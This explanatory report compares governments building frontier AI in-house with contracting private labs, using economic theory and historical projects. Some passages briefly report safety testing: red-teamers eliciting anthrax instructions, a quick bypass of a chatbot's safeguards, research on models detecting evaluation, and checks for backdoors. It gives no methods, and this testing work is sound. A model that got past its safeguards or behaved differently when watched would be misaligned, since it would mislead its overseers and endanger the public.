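# Building frontier AI capacity inside government versus contracting private labs

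## What does it mean to build in-house or to contract?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 these are systems such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, which write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Private companies make them. A government that wants one for its tax office or its armed forces can pay a company for it, or it can hire researchers, acquire computers and try to make its own.

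In-house capacity is the staff, computing power and authority that a government holds and can direct without a supplier's consent. Contracting means paying a private developer for access to a model, for a custom model or for research. As far as the public record shows, no government has trained a frontier model, so the case for building rests mostly on analogy with other technologies and on a few small public bodies that test models rather than make them. The case for contracting can draw on actual contracts, though only from a short period.

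The two also mix easily. Making a model takes several stages, and a government can own one and buy the next.

### From research to deployment

Staff begin with research, running many small experiments to learn which designs, data and training methods are worth scaling up. These experiments use a lot of computing power before any product exists. In the main training run, thousands of specialised chips then spend weeks or months adjusting the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Ownership of the model therefore depends mostly on who holds that file and who may lawfully use it.

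Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on smaller, chosen sets of material so that it follows instructions, declines certain requests or handles a speciality such as tax law. Testers measure what it can do and try to make it misbehave. Deployment puts it on servers where users can reach it, usually with some monitoring for misuse. The order is loose, since test results send developers back to fine-tuning and ordinary use reveals faults that the testers missed.

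*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 Vanderbilt University paper by Sitaraman and Pascal, divides the AI supply chain into hardware, cloud infrastructure, data and models, and applications. Its American examples show that public projects often rely on private companies for part of this chain. The National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot that gives researchers computing power, depends on AI companies to contribute some of it. A contractor developed and operated the Pentagon's Joint Common Foundation, a platform on a private cloud where defence staff could build AI models.

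A government can also handle the late stages of development itself and skip the early ones. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders put such models only a few months behind those of the leading companies, which they use as evidence that the companies may never make money. A ministry that fine-tunes an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines has a system that no supplier can switch off, but it still has to wait for someone else to release the next model.

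### Five arrangements, by degree of state control

The entries below give the usual position. A particular contract can change most of them.

| Arrangement | Who employs the staff | Who owns the machines | Who owns the model | Who can stop a training run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial licence | The developer | The developer or its cloud supplier | The developer | The developer |
| Custom model under contract | The developer | Usually the developer or its cloud supplier | Depends on the contract | The developer; the government can withhold money or use a right to halt, if it negotiated one |
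| State-owned laboratory run by a contractor | The contractor | The state | The state or the contractor, under the operating agreement | The sponsoring agency, through the contractor's managers |
| Government laboratory | The state | The state, unless it rents | The state | Officials, directly |
| Nationalised developer | The state or a state-owned company | The state, except for whatever the company rented | The state | Managers whom the state appoints |

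Under a commercial licence, an agency pays to use a model that the developer trained for general use. The agency can test the model, complain to the developer and cancel the licence. Developers sometimes install a model inside classified government systems, which brings it closer to state custody, though its ownership doesn't change. Anthropic did this with Claude, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

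Contract drafting matters most for custom models. An agency's right to keep the weights when the contract ends, give them to a rival firm, or stop the work partway through depends on what its negotiators thought to ask for.

The American science and nuclear laboratories are the established example of facilities that the state owns and contractors run. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the Department of Energy owns the site and the supercomputers, while the staff work for a contractor, UT-Battelle. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, complained that Sitaraman and Pascal wrote as if defence contracting were the only way for a government to work with industry, and ignored laboratories whose operators have decades of experience with technology companies. The complaint is fair, because these laboratories show that public ownership doesn't require civil-service employment, although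 arguments about "government AI" tend to combine the two. Oak Ridge is also a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a research body that the government funds and an outside organisation runs under a long-term agreement. Some proposals would use the same arrangement for frontier AI.

Officials direct the work themselves in a government laboratory, but they usually have to follow civil-service rules on hiring, pay and purchasing. Schneier and Sanders cite Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as countries that already operate public AI labs.

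They themselves propose that the United States nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies fail in the financial markets. They would split each company in two. Congress would oversee the research and product side much as it oversees national laboratories, and local or regional public bodies would own the computing side, like a water utility, under strict rules on what they charge. Pay would fall to civil-service levels, and staff who disliked that could leave. One difficulty is that a state that took over a developer could end up renting data centres from Amazon or Google. The Cairo Review notes how deeply the leading developers are embedded in cloud contracts, chip procurement and energy deals.

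Regulation gives a state a different kind of control, without any of these forms of ownership. The Cairo Review describes an escalation that begins with reporting and testing, moves to permission for particular training runs and deployments, then to classified joint work, and reaches outright seizure only after those have failed or in a crisis. In mid-2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 because of a reported way around its safeguards. The government showed it could hold up a release, but Anthropic kept its staff and weights, and the government was no closer to being able to build such a model itself.

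### What the British and American governments have now

Britain's main in-house body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI lists £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, over £15 million in research grants, and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. The £1.5 billion is the value of the national machines, not money AISI can spend.

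AISI mostly tests models and researches their risks. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) describes four AISI experts sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced instructions for making anthrax. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. AISI passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. Other staff study whether models can detect that they are being tested, and how people could keep control of a model whose aims differ somewhat from what was intended.

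AISI has no regulatory power and depends on what companies choose to show it. It claims "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers get no information about how the companies train their top models. The access is probably real but partial.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its official title now ends in "Super Intelligence" after a presidential order on terminology, described in Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists tasks including voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical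 dangers, and checks of foreign models for hidden backdoors. In May 2026 CAISI announced pre-release testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* puts the number of completed evaluations at more than 40. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page, last updated at the end of September, lists six teams across Washington and San Francisco, none of which was hiring.

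CAISI has much less money than AISI, though estimates of the gap vary. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan that covers two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, including the loan. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, excluding the loan. AISI's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used, which roughly fits both estimates. Transformer also puts AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's, which would mean CAISI has a few dozen people. By November 2026, CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

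On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, twenty times CAISI's yearly appropriation. A ceiling is the most that the government may spend, and actual payments can be far lower. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps by itself, for military, intelligence and office work. CDAO called its approach "commercial-first", and it was also giving staff ordinary access to commercial models through existing Army and Pentagon platforms. As announced, the agreements fall somewhere between a licence and a custom model, because the Pentagon was paying companies to adapt their own technology to its work.

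### Who wants more in-house capacity, and who objects

Some people who want more government AI capacity are asking for staff to test models. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it, against $27 million in the president's 2027 budget request. IFP argues that officials learn too little, too late. Weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model able to carry out large cyberattacks largely by itself, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to it. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. More capacity of this kind would make the government an informed buyer, with enough expertise to specify, test and reject what it buys from outside, but it would not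 make the government a developer. IFP sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or under $6 million a year even in the $84 million version.

Others want the government to make models. Sitaraman and Pascal propose a "public option", in which the state owns and runs data centres, data sets and models alongside the private ones and employs far more technical staff. They argue that this would increase innovation, because public teams would direct their work at national needs, whereas dominant firms that face little competition tend to stop innovating. They say it would also make the government more independent. A sole supplier can raise its prices once an agency has no alternative, and its owners can withhold a service because they dislike a policy. Sitaraman and Pascal cite Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine. (In early 2026 the Pentagon and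 Anthropic fell out over the company's limits on military use.) They also expect private firms to neglect work that earns little profit, such as improving veterans' benefits. Finally, they argue that staff who can build a system can also judge a contractor's, so in-house skill is useful even when the government buys. That last argument seems the strongest to weigh against IFP's plan, because it is the only one that a well-funded testing body could partly satisfy.

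Schneier, in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, compares a public model to the postal system, a universal service that sets a standard for private rivals to beat. Ezra Klein brought the idea to a wider audience in the New York Times on 31 May 2026. According to the summary in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), he called for a publicly controlled frontier-level model, subsidised computing for universities and public agencies, and guaranteed government markets for AI that solves public problems. A guaranteed market is a form of contracting, so this agenda combines contracting with building in-house.

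Public shareholding is a separate idea, although it is often debated alongside building in-house and contracting. A stake in an AI company might bring the government dividends and votes, but it would not put engineers or chips under an agency's direction. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the large AI companies to give half of their equity to a sovereign wealth fund, and President Trump has said that a government stake "would be a beautiful thing". In his reply, *Government-owned AI is a terrible idea*, former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg (2026) accuses both parties of focusing on immediate financial gain and ignoring the longer term.

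Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues on principle in the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) that the state should stay out of production altogether. He is happy for government to use AI but thinks it should not develop models, just as it should not build mobile phones. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treats the present calls for state control as the latest of many, because every major technology has attracted such calls.

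Most of Nighohossian's supporting reasons are practical, and evidence could count against them. He expects that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished, that chips and engineers would cost more than the state can sensibly pay, that legislators would fight over where to put the data centres, and that whoever held power would decide which sources the model treats as reliable. His best-known example is Healthcare.gov, the federal insurance website that failed at its launch in 2013. Sitaraman and Pascal cite the same launch as a failure of contracting out. It supports their argument better than his, since private contractors built the site, though it also reflects badly on the officials who managed them.

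Unease about the state extends beyond free-marketeers. In *china has all but caught up the us*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI companies, suggested turning their labs into national laboratories open to accredited scientists, but worried that the government might use the data for mass surveillance.

### Five tests for the comparison

These arguments combine several disputes, and five criteria help to separate them. Cost is the total a government pays for a given level of capability, including the staff it needs to supervise a contractor. Recruitment is whether it can attract and keep people who could earn far more at a developer. Speed covers the time to a first working system and the ability to keep up afterwards, which may be harder. Accountability concerns who must answer to legislators, courts and voters when a system does harm or officials misuse it.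 Safety is whether a developer or public body keeps the limits, tests and research it would otherwise maintain when a customer or minister presses against them. An arrangement can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, a government laboratory may be clearly accountable to a minister, who then orders it to drop its safety tests.

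## When does economic theory favour making over buying?

Economists treat the choice between building AI capacity inside government and contracting private labs as a make-or-buy decision, the same one a carmaker faces over its engines. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argue that ownership matters because contracts are incomplete. No contract can specify every aspect of quality in advance, and the owner of the facility has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. If a government could write down everything it wanted, the choice would hardly matter, because it could put the same terms into a supplier's contract or an employee's job description.

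Their main example is prisons. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, which tended to require a written policy on a subject without specifying its content. A company called ESMOR ran an immigration detention centre in New Jersey under a contract that named the types of worker it should hire. The contract still left ESMOR enough leeway to hire guards whose experience was in guarding warehouse goods. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

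### Cutting costs and improving quality

In the Hart model, one manager runs the facility, either as a contractor who owns it or as a public employee. He can put effort *e* into finding ways to cut costs, which save c(e) but lower quality by b(e). He can also put effort *i* into finding ways to improve the service, which are worth β(i) after their own costs. Each unit of effort costs him 1. He and the government can both observe the results, but neither could prove them in court, so the original contract can't reward or forbid them. The two bargain afterwards, and each gets half of any gain from agreeing.

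In the conditions below, a prime marks what one more unit of effort adds. Each unit costs 1, so effort should stop where the last unit brings in exactly 1.

| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social optimum | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Public employee | (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 |

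The contractor can cut costs without asking anyone. He keeps the whole saving while the government bears the damage, so he ignores the damage when deciding how much to cut, and he cuts too much. He can't profit from an improvement until the government agrees to pay for it, and bargaining leaves him half its value, so he improves the service less than he should.

The employee needs the government's permission for any change. The two bargain over the saving minus the damage, so b′ comes back into the condition. But his incentives are weak. Once he has had a good idea, the government can hire somebody else to carry out a share 1 − λ of it, where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how hard he is to replace. He bargains only over the remaining share λ and gets half of that. He therefore does too little cost-cutting and too little improvement, and he never puts more into improvement than the contractor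 would.

Costs are always lower under contract in this model, while quality can go either way.

### A worked example

Let the cost saving be 4√e and the quality loss θ times that saving, so that θ is the value of quality lost for each pound saved. Let the quality gain be 4√i and set λ at 0.5. (The paper assumes that damage accelerates as effort rises. Here it doesn't, but the net saving still has diminishing returns, so the conditions hold.)

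The contractor's first condition becomes 2/√e = 1, so e = 4, and his second becomes 1/√i = 1, so i = 1. For the employee, e = 0.25(1 − θ)² and i = 0.25. Total surplus is the saving, minus the quality loss, plus the quality gain, minus all the effort. It leaves out the value of the basic service, which is the same whether a contractor or an employee provides it.

| θ | Arrangement | Cost saving | Quality loss | Quality gain | Effort | Total surplus |
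| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Social optimum | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | Contractor | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | Employee | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 2.19 |
| 0.8 | Social optimum | 1.6 | 1.28 | 8.0 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| 0.8 | Contractor | 8.0 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | Employee | 0.4 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 0.26 | 1.82 |

The better choice switches from the contractor to the employee as θ rises past about 0.63. Below about 0.30, the contractor delivers better quality and lower costs. Between 0.30 and 0.63, the contractor's quality is worse than the employee's, but the savings are large enough to make up for it.

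The switching point depends heavily on the other numbers. If the employee is irreplaceable (λ = 1), in-house provision is better from θ = 1/3 upwards. If λ stays at 0.5 but improvements are worth twice as much (8√i instead of 4√i), contracting is better at every θ up to 1, where the quality loss cancels the saving. So the choice for frontier AI depends at least as much on the value of invention as on the damage from cost-cutting.

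I would put limited weight on a high λ as an argument for a government laboratory, even though top AI researchers are hard to replace. Hart and colleagues assume that public managers are easier to replace than private ones. A later paper, *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, derives public managers' weak incentives from a lack of control rights. It traces that lack to softer budget constraints, meaning that the government is more willing to cover overspending. That explanation could apply to an irreplaceable researcher too.

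### What an AI contract can specify

Hart and colleagues thought weapons were a straightforward case for contracting, because invention matters enormously in weapons design and the buyer can write performance requirements. They found the case for public prisons reasonably persuasive, because there is little to invent and the harm from cutting costs may be about as large as the savings. In *State versus Private Ownership*, Shleifer argues more generally that private ownership is usually better where the incentives to innovate and contain costs must be strong, and that contracts or regulation can address many of the social goals.

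Invention is important in frontier AI, as it is in weapons, and a contract can specify only part of the quality an agency wants. The agency can specify a test score, a response time, a price per query or a list of dangerous capabilities to check. It would struggle to write terms that make testers look hard enough for faults nobody has thought of, or report a bad result the day before a launch. A clause requiring "adequate testing" would constrain a lab little, just as a standard requiring a written policy constrains a prison little.

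θ therefore differs from one saving to another at the same developer. Serving the same model on fewer chips may barely reduce quality. Dropping two weeks of safety tests could do more harm than the savings are worth, which would put θ above 1. Hart and colleagues exclude that case by assumption, but acknowledge that it can arise, for instance when a contractor doesn't train its guards. The theory then gives a government reason to buy the engineering and keep control of the testing.

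In the Hart model, the government can observe quality but can't prove it to a judge. With AI, it often can't observe quality either, because companies don't tell even AISI how they train their top models. The government can't bargain to reverse a shortcut it doesn't know about, and it won't pay for an improvement it can't recognise. This strengthens the case for being an informed buyer.

Competition could reduce a contractor's incentive to cut quality to save money. The basic Hart model has one buyer and one facility, whereas an AI developer under a commercial licence sells much the same product to many customers. If customers can judge quality and switch suppliers, a contractor who lowers it loses business. Hart and colleagues expect this to help more with schools than with hospitals, since patients often can't tell when a hospital has skipped some care. AI customers can probably judge how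 well a model writes code about as well as parents can judge a school. Like patients, though, they are less able to judge safety, and an unsafe model may also harm people who aren't customers.

### Dependence on one supplier

Hold-up happens when one side commits to a relationship and the other uses that commitment to extract better terms. Suppose a ministry spends two years rebuilding its casework around one company's AI model. If the law then changes and the ministry needs the model altered, the company can charge almost as much as it would cost the ministry to start again elsewhere. A ministry that expects this may not rebuild at all.

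Hart and colleagues use hold-up to explain why governments don't contract out foreign policy. The government would have to pay the contractor every time it changed its policy towards a country. Bidders could in principle pay in advance for this bargaining power, but they may not have enough money. Their discussion of armed forces bears more directly on AI. A general can also try to hold up the state, but a government that suspects him can dismiss him early. With a private army, it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might come too late. An agency worried about how a developer is handling a dangerous model is in a similar position, unless it negotiated a right to inspect or halt the work.

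Rival suppliers considerably weaken the argument about price. The Pentagon has agreements with four developers, and open-weight models give any agency a fallback. Competition helps less once an agency has fine-tuned one company's model on classified material and trained its staff to use it, because much of that work would lose its value if the agency switched suppliers. Competition also doesn't help if every supplier refuses the same request. Hart and colleagues add that a government can switch between competing public managers as well as between contractors, so having several suppliers isn't necessarily a reason to prefer private ones.

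The supplier also risks hold-up, because a developer that builds a custom model for classified work may have only one possible customer, which can then press for a lower price or different terms. Building in-house doesn't eliminate hold-up, since the only researcher who understands how the training system works can threaten to leave.

### Work that needs loyalty to the state

*Public and Private Bureaucracies* (Williamson, 1999) argues that most of what would go wrong with a privatised foreign ministry would not be hold-up. Williamson divides the response to an unexpected event into eight steps, from noticing it and working out the options to carrying out a decision and adjusting it afterwards. Only one of these steps involves renegotiating with the contractor. Throughout, a president needs honest information and prompt compliance. Williamson calls this probity, meaning loyalty and rectitude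 in doing the work. He uses the political scientist James Q. Wilson's term "sovereign transactions" for tasks that especially need probity, such as foreign affairs, the military and foreign intelligence.

On this view, some unpopular features of public agencies serve a purpose. Flat pay, secure jobs and a rule that unspent money returns to the treasury leave officials with little to gain from slanting advice or cutting corners. The same features make some officials slow or lazy, a drawback that Williamson accepts for this kind of work. A private firm can't reproduce the arrangement, because its owners keep any money it saves and so will look for savings. A regulated firm comes closer, but its regulator stands between the president and the people doing the job.

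It doesn't follow that governments should build their own military AI. Williamson thought a state should rarely produce what it can procure, with exceptions for special circumstances such as the Manhattan Project, when time was critical. For defence, he suggested keeping policy inside government and privatising procurement. That division works if the AI model is equipment, like one that corrects the spelling in intelligence reports. But a model that selects which reports reach the president does part of the job for which Williamson wanted loyal officials, and the Pentagon's "agentic" workflows could move models towards such work. The state has a reason to control the training of such models, or at least inspect it closely, which doesn't apply to a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits.

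Dagdeviren and Robertson (2015), in *A Critical Assessment of Transaction Cost Theory and Governance of Public Services*, object that Williamson's framework is underdeveloped, concentrates on sovereign administration and doesn't suit many other public services. I think that is a good reason not to apply the framework to all government AI. It also fits some in-house bodies better than others. A testing institute may well want cautious staff with no stake in the result, whereas a laboratory trying to overtake OpenAI would need more zealous staff.

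### Ownership by whoever cares most

The contractor in the Hart model cares only about money. Besley and Ghatak, in *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* (2001), ask what happens when both sides value a project's results whether or not they take part in it.

Besley and Ghatak give the example of a school. A government can improve it at a cost of 2 and values the improvement at 1. A charity values the improvement at 5 but cannot make it. If the government owns the school and makes the improvement, the charity gets its benefit of 5 anyway and has no reason to contribute. The government foresees this and does nothing. If the charity owns the school, the improvement is worthless to both unless they agree to finish it together. They bargain and split the total benefit of 6 equally, so the government receives 3 for a cost of 2 and goes ahead. Besley and Ghatak conclude that the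 party that values the project most should own it, even if the other party does all the investing.

AI safety is plausibly a public good of this kind. A model that refuses to help with a bioweapon protects people no matter who owns the servers. If the government cares about that more than the developer does, their basic result favours public ownership even when the developer has all the skill.

This result has exceptions that matter a great deal here. A contractor that cares only about profit should still own the project if its investment is important enough, as a frontier developer's probably is. Commercial revenue strengthens the developer's claim, because the investor may be the better owner when an investment also produces private gains. The result can also fail when the parties disagree about what the project should look like, as they might over religious teaching in a school. A developer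 and a defence ministry could easily disagree as much about a model's limits.

Some AI companies say they care about safety for its own sake. Besley and Ghatak observe that a contractor who values quality weakens the case for state ownership, because he holds back from savings that would harm quality. In the worked example at θ = 0.8, suppose the contractor treats half of the quality loss as his own and nothing else changes. He then cuts costs much less, and total surplus under contract rises from 0.6 to 2.52, well above the 1.82 available in-house. A buyer therefore has good reason to find out whether a developer will still protect safety when doing so costs it money.

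### Staff who share the mission

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), also by Besley and Ghatak, examines staff rather than owners. In its model, a worker's effort determines the chance that a project succeeds, and equals the bonus for success plus the value the worker personally places on that success. If the worker has poor offers elsewhere, the employer's best bonus is half the difference between the project's value to the employer and its value to the worker, or zero if the worker values it more.

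Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer. A worker indifferent to the project gets a bonus of 0.3 and supplies effort of 0.3. A worker who values success at 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2 and supplies effort of 0.4. The employer gets more effort for a smaller bonus, which is why a good match between staff and mission is so valuable.

When a worker has good outside offers, the market sets the bonus, and the shared mission only takes a fixed amount off it. Using the same numbers, a worker who would otherwise require a bonus of 0.5 accepts 0.3. The discount stays at 0.2 however high the outside offers go, and beyond some point the employer can't hire the worker without making a loss. Barigozzi and Burani note that researchers have documented lower earnings in public firms than in private ones, and in non-profit organisations than in for-profit ones. Such a discount therefore exists, but in AI it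 would have to cover a far larger pay gap than in most occupations.

Private firms can have missions too. Besley and Ghatak's examples include the Body Shop, a profit-making retailer that opposed animal testing. An AI developer with a credible commitment to safety can appeal to the same researchers as a public institute and pay them more.

Public bodies are also vulnerable to elections, which can replace the person who sets the mission. Staff who joined for the old mission are then less motivated, until people who prefer the new one replace them. Contracting doesn't remove this risk. Besley and Ghatak expect a government that funds a private organisation to push it towards the government's preferred way of working, which can demotivate its existing staff.

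### If the government doesn't want the quality

The Hart model favours in-house provision on the assumption that the government wants the quality a contractor neglects. Hart and colleagues first assume that the government's interests match society's, then consider two exceptions. Corrupt politicians contract out too much, because a private owner will pay a larger bribe than a public manager with no job security. Politicians who hand out jobs to supporters keep too much in-house. Both could happen in AI, where companies want contracts and legislators want data centres in their districts. Neither case covers a government that understands a safeguard but would rather not have it.

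The government's veto protects quality only if the government would use it for that purpose. An armed force might instead see a developer's usage policy as an obstacle, as the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic in early 2026 suggests. In-house ownership then loses much of its advantage. In the worked example at θ = 0.8, a government that ignored the damage from cost cutting would let the in-house quality loss rise from 0.32 to 1.6. That is still far below the contractor's 6.4, but only because the employee has so little incentive to look for cuts. A minister who wants a safeguard removed can order it without an employee suggesting it.

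The developer may then be the party that cares more, which on Besley and Ghatak's reasoning favours private ownership. They think private involvement is most likely to benefit society where the government undervalues the good in question. They also warn that an overzealous organisation can supply too much of it, and a defence ministry frustrated by a reluctant AI company would make roughly that complaint. The theory can't show whether the ministry or the company has judged the public's interest correctly.

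Ownership helps the developer only while it keeps the right to refuse a use. The developer gives up that right if it accepts an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's own policy forbids it.

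## How have state-built and contracted projects fared?

The theory depends on quantities nobody has measured for AI, such as how much less a public laboratory would invent than a private one. Past projects offer a rough guide. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) combines a count of such projects with a forecast of who will build the most important AI systems in the United States.

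### Eleven forecasters and 35 innovations

The forecast came from a three-hour online workshop. Of the 26 people invited, 11 took part, including six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy. The specialists had worked in places such as the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of AI companies. Participants first wrote their forecasts and reasons alone. They then read one another's under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, debated, and revised their forecasts where they saw fit. The organisers averaged the final figures and didn't press for a consensus.

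Participants assumed that by the end of 2035, someone in the United States would develop an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. They then estimated the chance that a government-led project would be the first to build one. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished model to deploy as it chose. A project would not qualify just because the president could halt a company's training run, or just because a law made companies hand over a copy of certain finished models.

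A company working under contract can qualify under this definition, because it doesn't matter who employs the researchers. The average forecast was 34%, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%.

| Form of government-led project | Average forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory from start to finish | 4% |
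| Company nationalised partway through | 4% |
| Company compelled by law to build the system | 3% |

Even if the government took charge, participants mostly expected it to rely on private laboratories. The 4% for a government laboratory is low even though the category included state-owned laboratories run by contractors. Four participants said government laboratories were far behind industry in computing power and especially in talent. Consortia did well partly because the government would not have to choose one laboratory over the others. The category was also very broad, covering any two laboratories, public or private.

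The historical data covered 35 American innovations in five overlapping categories. Governments led 23% of past AI developments, 40% of general-purpose technologies, 57% of technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, 63% of ambitious scientific and engineering projects, and 78% of megaprojects. The precedent for frontier AI therefore depends heavily on whether it is more like earlier AI or a megaproject. A megaproject had to cost more than 0.1% of US national income, which few private firms could once afford. The largest technology companies now spend on that scale, so I would give the 78% figure less weight.

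The organisers' statistical tool gave a 59% chance of a government-led project, with an interval of 21 to 88%, when all five kinds were weighted equally. Eight of the 11 participants raised their forecasts because of the historical data, but the group's final forecast was still well below 59%.

The panel is too small to establish that the right figure is 34% rather than 20% or 50%. If one participant had raised their nationalisation forecast by 33 points, the average would have risen by three, so the order of the last three rows in the table means little. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy specialists 40%, and the discussion changed few minds. The ranking is more informative than the percentages, because participants who disagreed about the overall chance tended to rank the different forms similarly. Four participants thought the system might arrive before a slow-moving government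 could organise a project, an objection that has become stronger since 2025.

### Who did the work in three American projects

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gives the Manhattan Project as an example of a consortium. The US Army controlled the project, owned its main sites and spent about $2 billion by the end of 1945, but contractors ran the laboratories and factories. The University of California managed Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs. Tennessee Eastman, a Kodak subsidiary, and Union Carbide each ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, and DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford. The Army had planned to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform but dropped the idea after physicists it wanted to recruit objected.

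DuPont's contract largely avoided the cost-cutting problem in the Hart model. The government reimbursed the company's costs and paid it a fee of one dollar, so DuPont couldn't keep any savings. Its engineers designed the reactors with about 500 fuel channels beyond the 1,500 the physicists had asked for, which some of the physicists thought was excessive. When the first reactor started up in September 1944, it soon lost power because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing neutrons. The spare channels could hold enough extra uranium to overcome the problem. A contract could not have required them for that purpose, because nobody had foreseen the fault.

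These terms also gave DuPont little reason to economise, which a government at war could tolerate. They would be hard to repeat with an AI company, because a developer that moves its best staff to a government project gives up commercial revenue, whereas nobody else was buying plutonium in 1943. State ownership also didn't stop Hanford from releasing radioactive waste into the air, the soil and the Columbia River, and the government is still paying for the clean-up.

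In the Apollo programme, companies did most of the work and NASA kept engineers who could judge it. Between 80% and 90% of NASA's spending in the 1960s went to outside organisations, and contractors employed about ten times as many people as NASA did. North American Aviation built the command module, Grumman the lunar lander and Boeing the first stage of the Saturn V rocket. NASA's engineers in Alabama built some of the early rocket stages themselves before industry took over production, so they knew from experience what the work involved.

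NASA's expertise in overseeing contractors had a mixed record. Late in 1965 the director of the Apollo programme, General Samuel Phillips, led a team that reviewed North American's operations, and he sent the company a severe critique of its delays, costs and workmanship. In January 1967 a fire in one of the company's command modules killed three astronauts during a ground test. NASA had identified the company's problems more than a year earlier, but it had also approved the test, in which high-pressure pure oxygen filled the cabin. After the fire, NASA and North American redesigned the module, and astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969. Apollo is good evidence for the value of being an informed buyer, though NASA had some 36,000 staff at its peak, far more than AISI or CAISI.

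The Naval Aircraft Factory in Philadelphia was the only one of the three in which government employees did most of the production. The US Navy established it in 1917, when aircraft were scarce, partly to find out what they should cost. Its first product was a flying boat designed by Curtiss, a private company, so the Navy could compare its own costs with a private price for nearly the same aircraft.

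Manufacturers resented the competition. After the war, the Navy cut production and used the plant mostly for experiments and testing. Congress revived production in 1934 with a law that reserved at least a tenth of naval aircraft for government plants, and the factory then built nearly 1,000 training biplanes. It stopped making aircraft in 1945.

A public plant helps the government check suppliers' prices only if its accounts are honest. It pays no dividends or taxes, and a manager who wants to look efficient can leave out rent and overheads. A public AI laboratory could train a modest model and record every cost, which would help an agency judge a supplier's price for fine-tuning. The Navy could check Curtiss's prices by building the same flying boat, but the laboratory couldn't build the same model as OpenAI, so its records would be much less help in judging the price of a frontier model.

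### Publicly funded models in Switzerland and Abu Dhabi

Switzerland's Apertus is probably the best-documented language model from a public institution. The federal technology institutes in Zurich and Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using roughly six million chip-hours on a public supercomputer.

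The wider Swiss AI Initiative, which produced Apertus, has more than 800 affiliated researchers, but many are academics with other work. It has about 20 million Swiss francs over four years, plus time on the supercomputer. When Apertus came out, OpenAI already had thousands of employees and was spending billions of dollars a year on computing.

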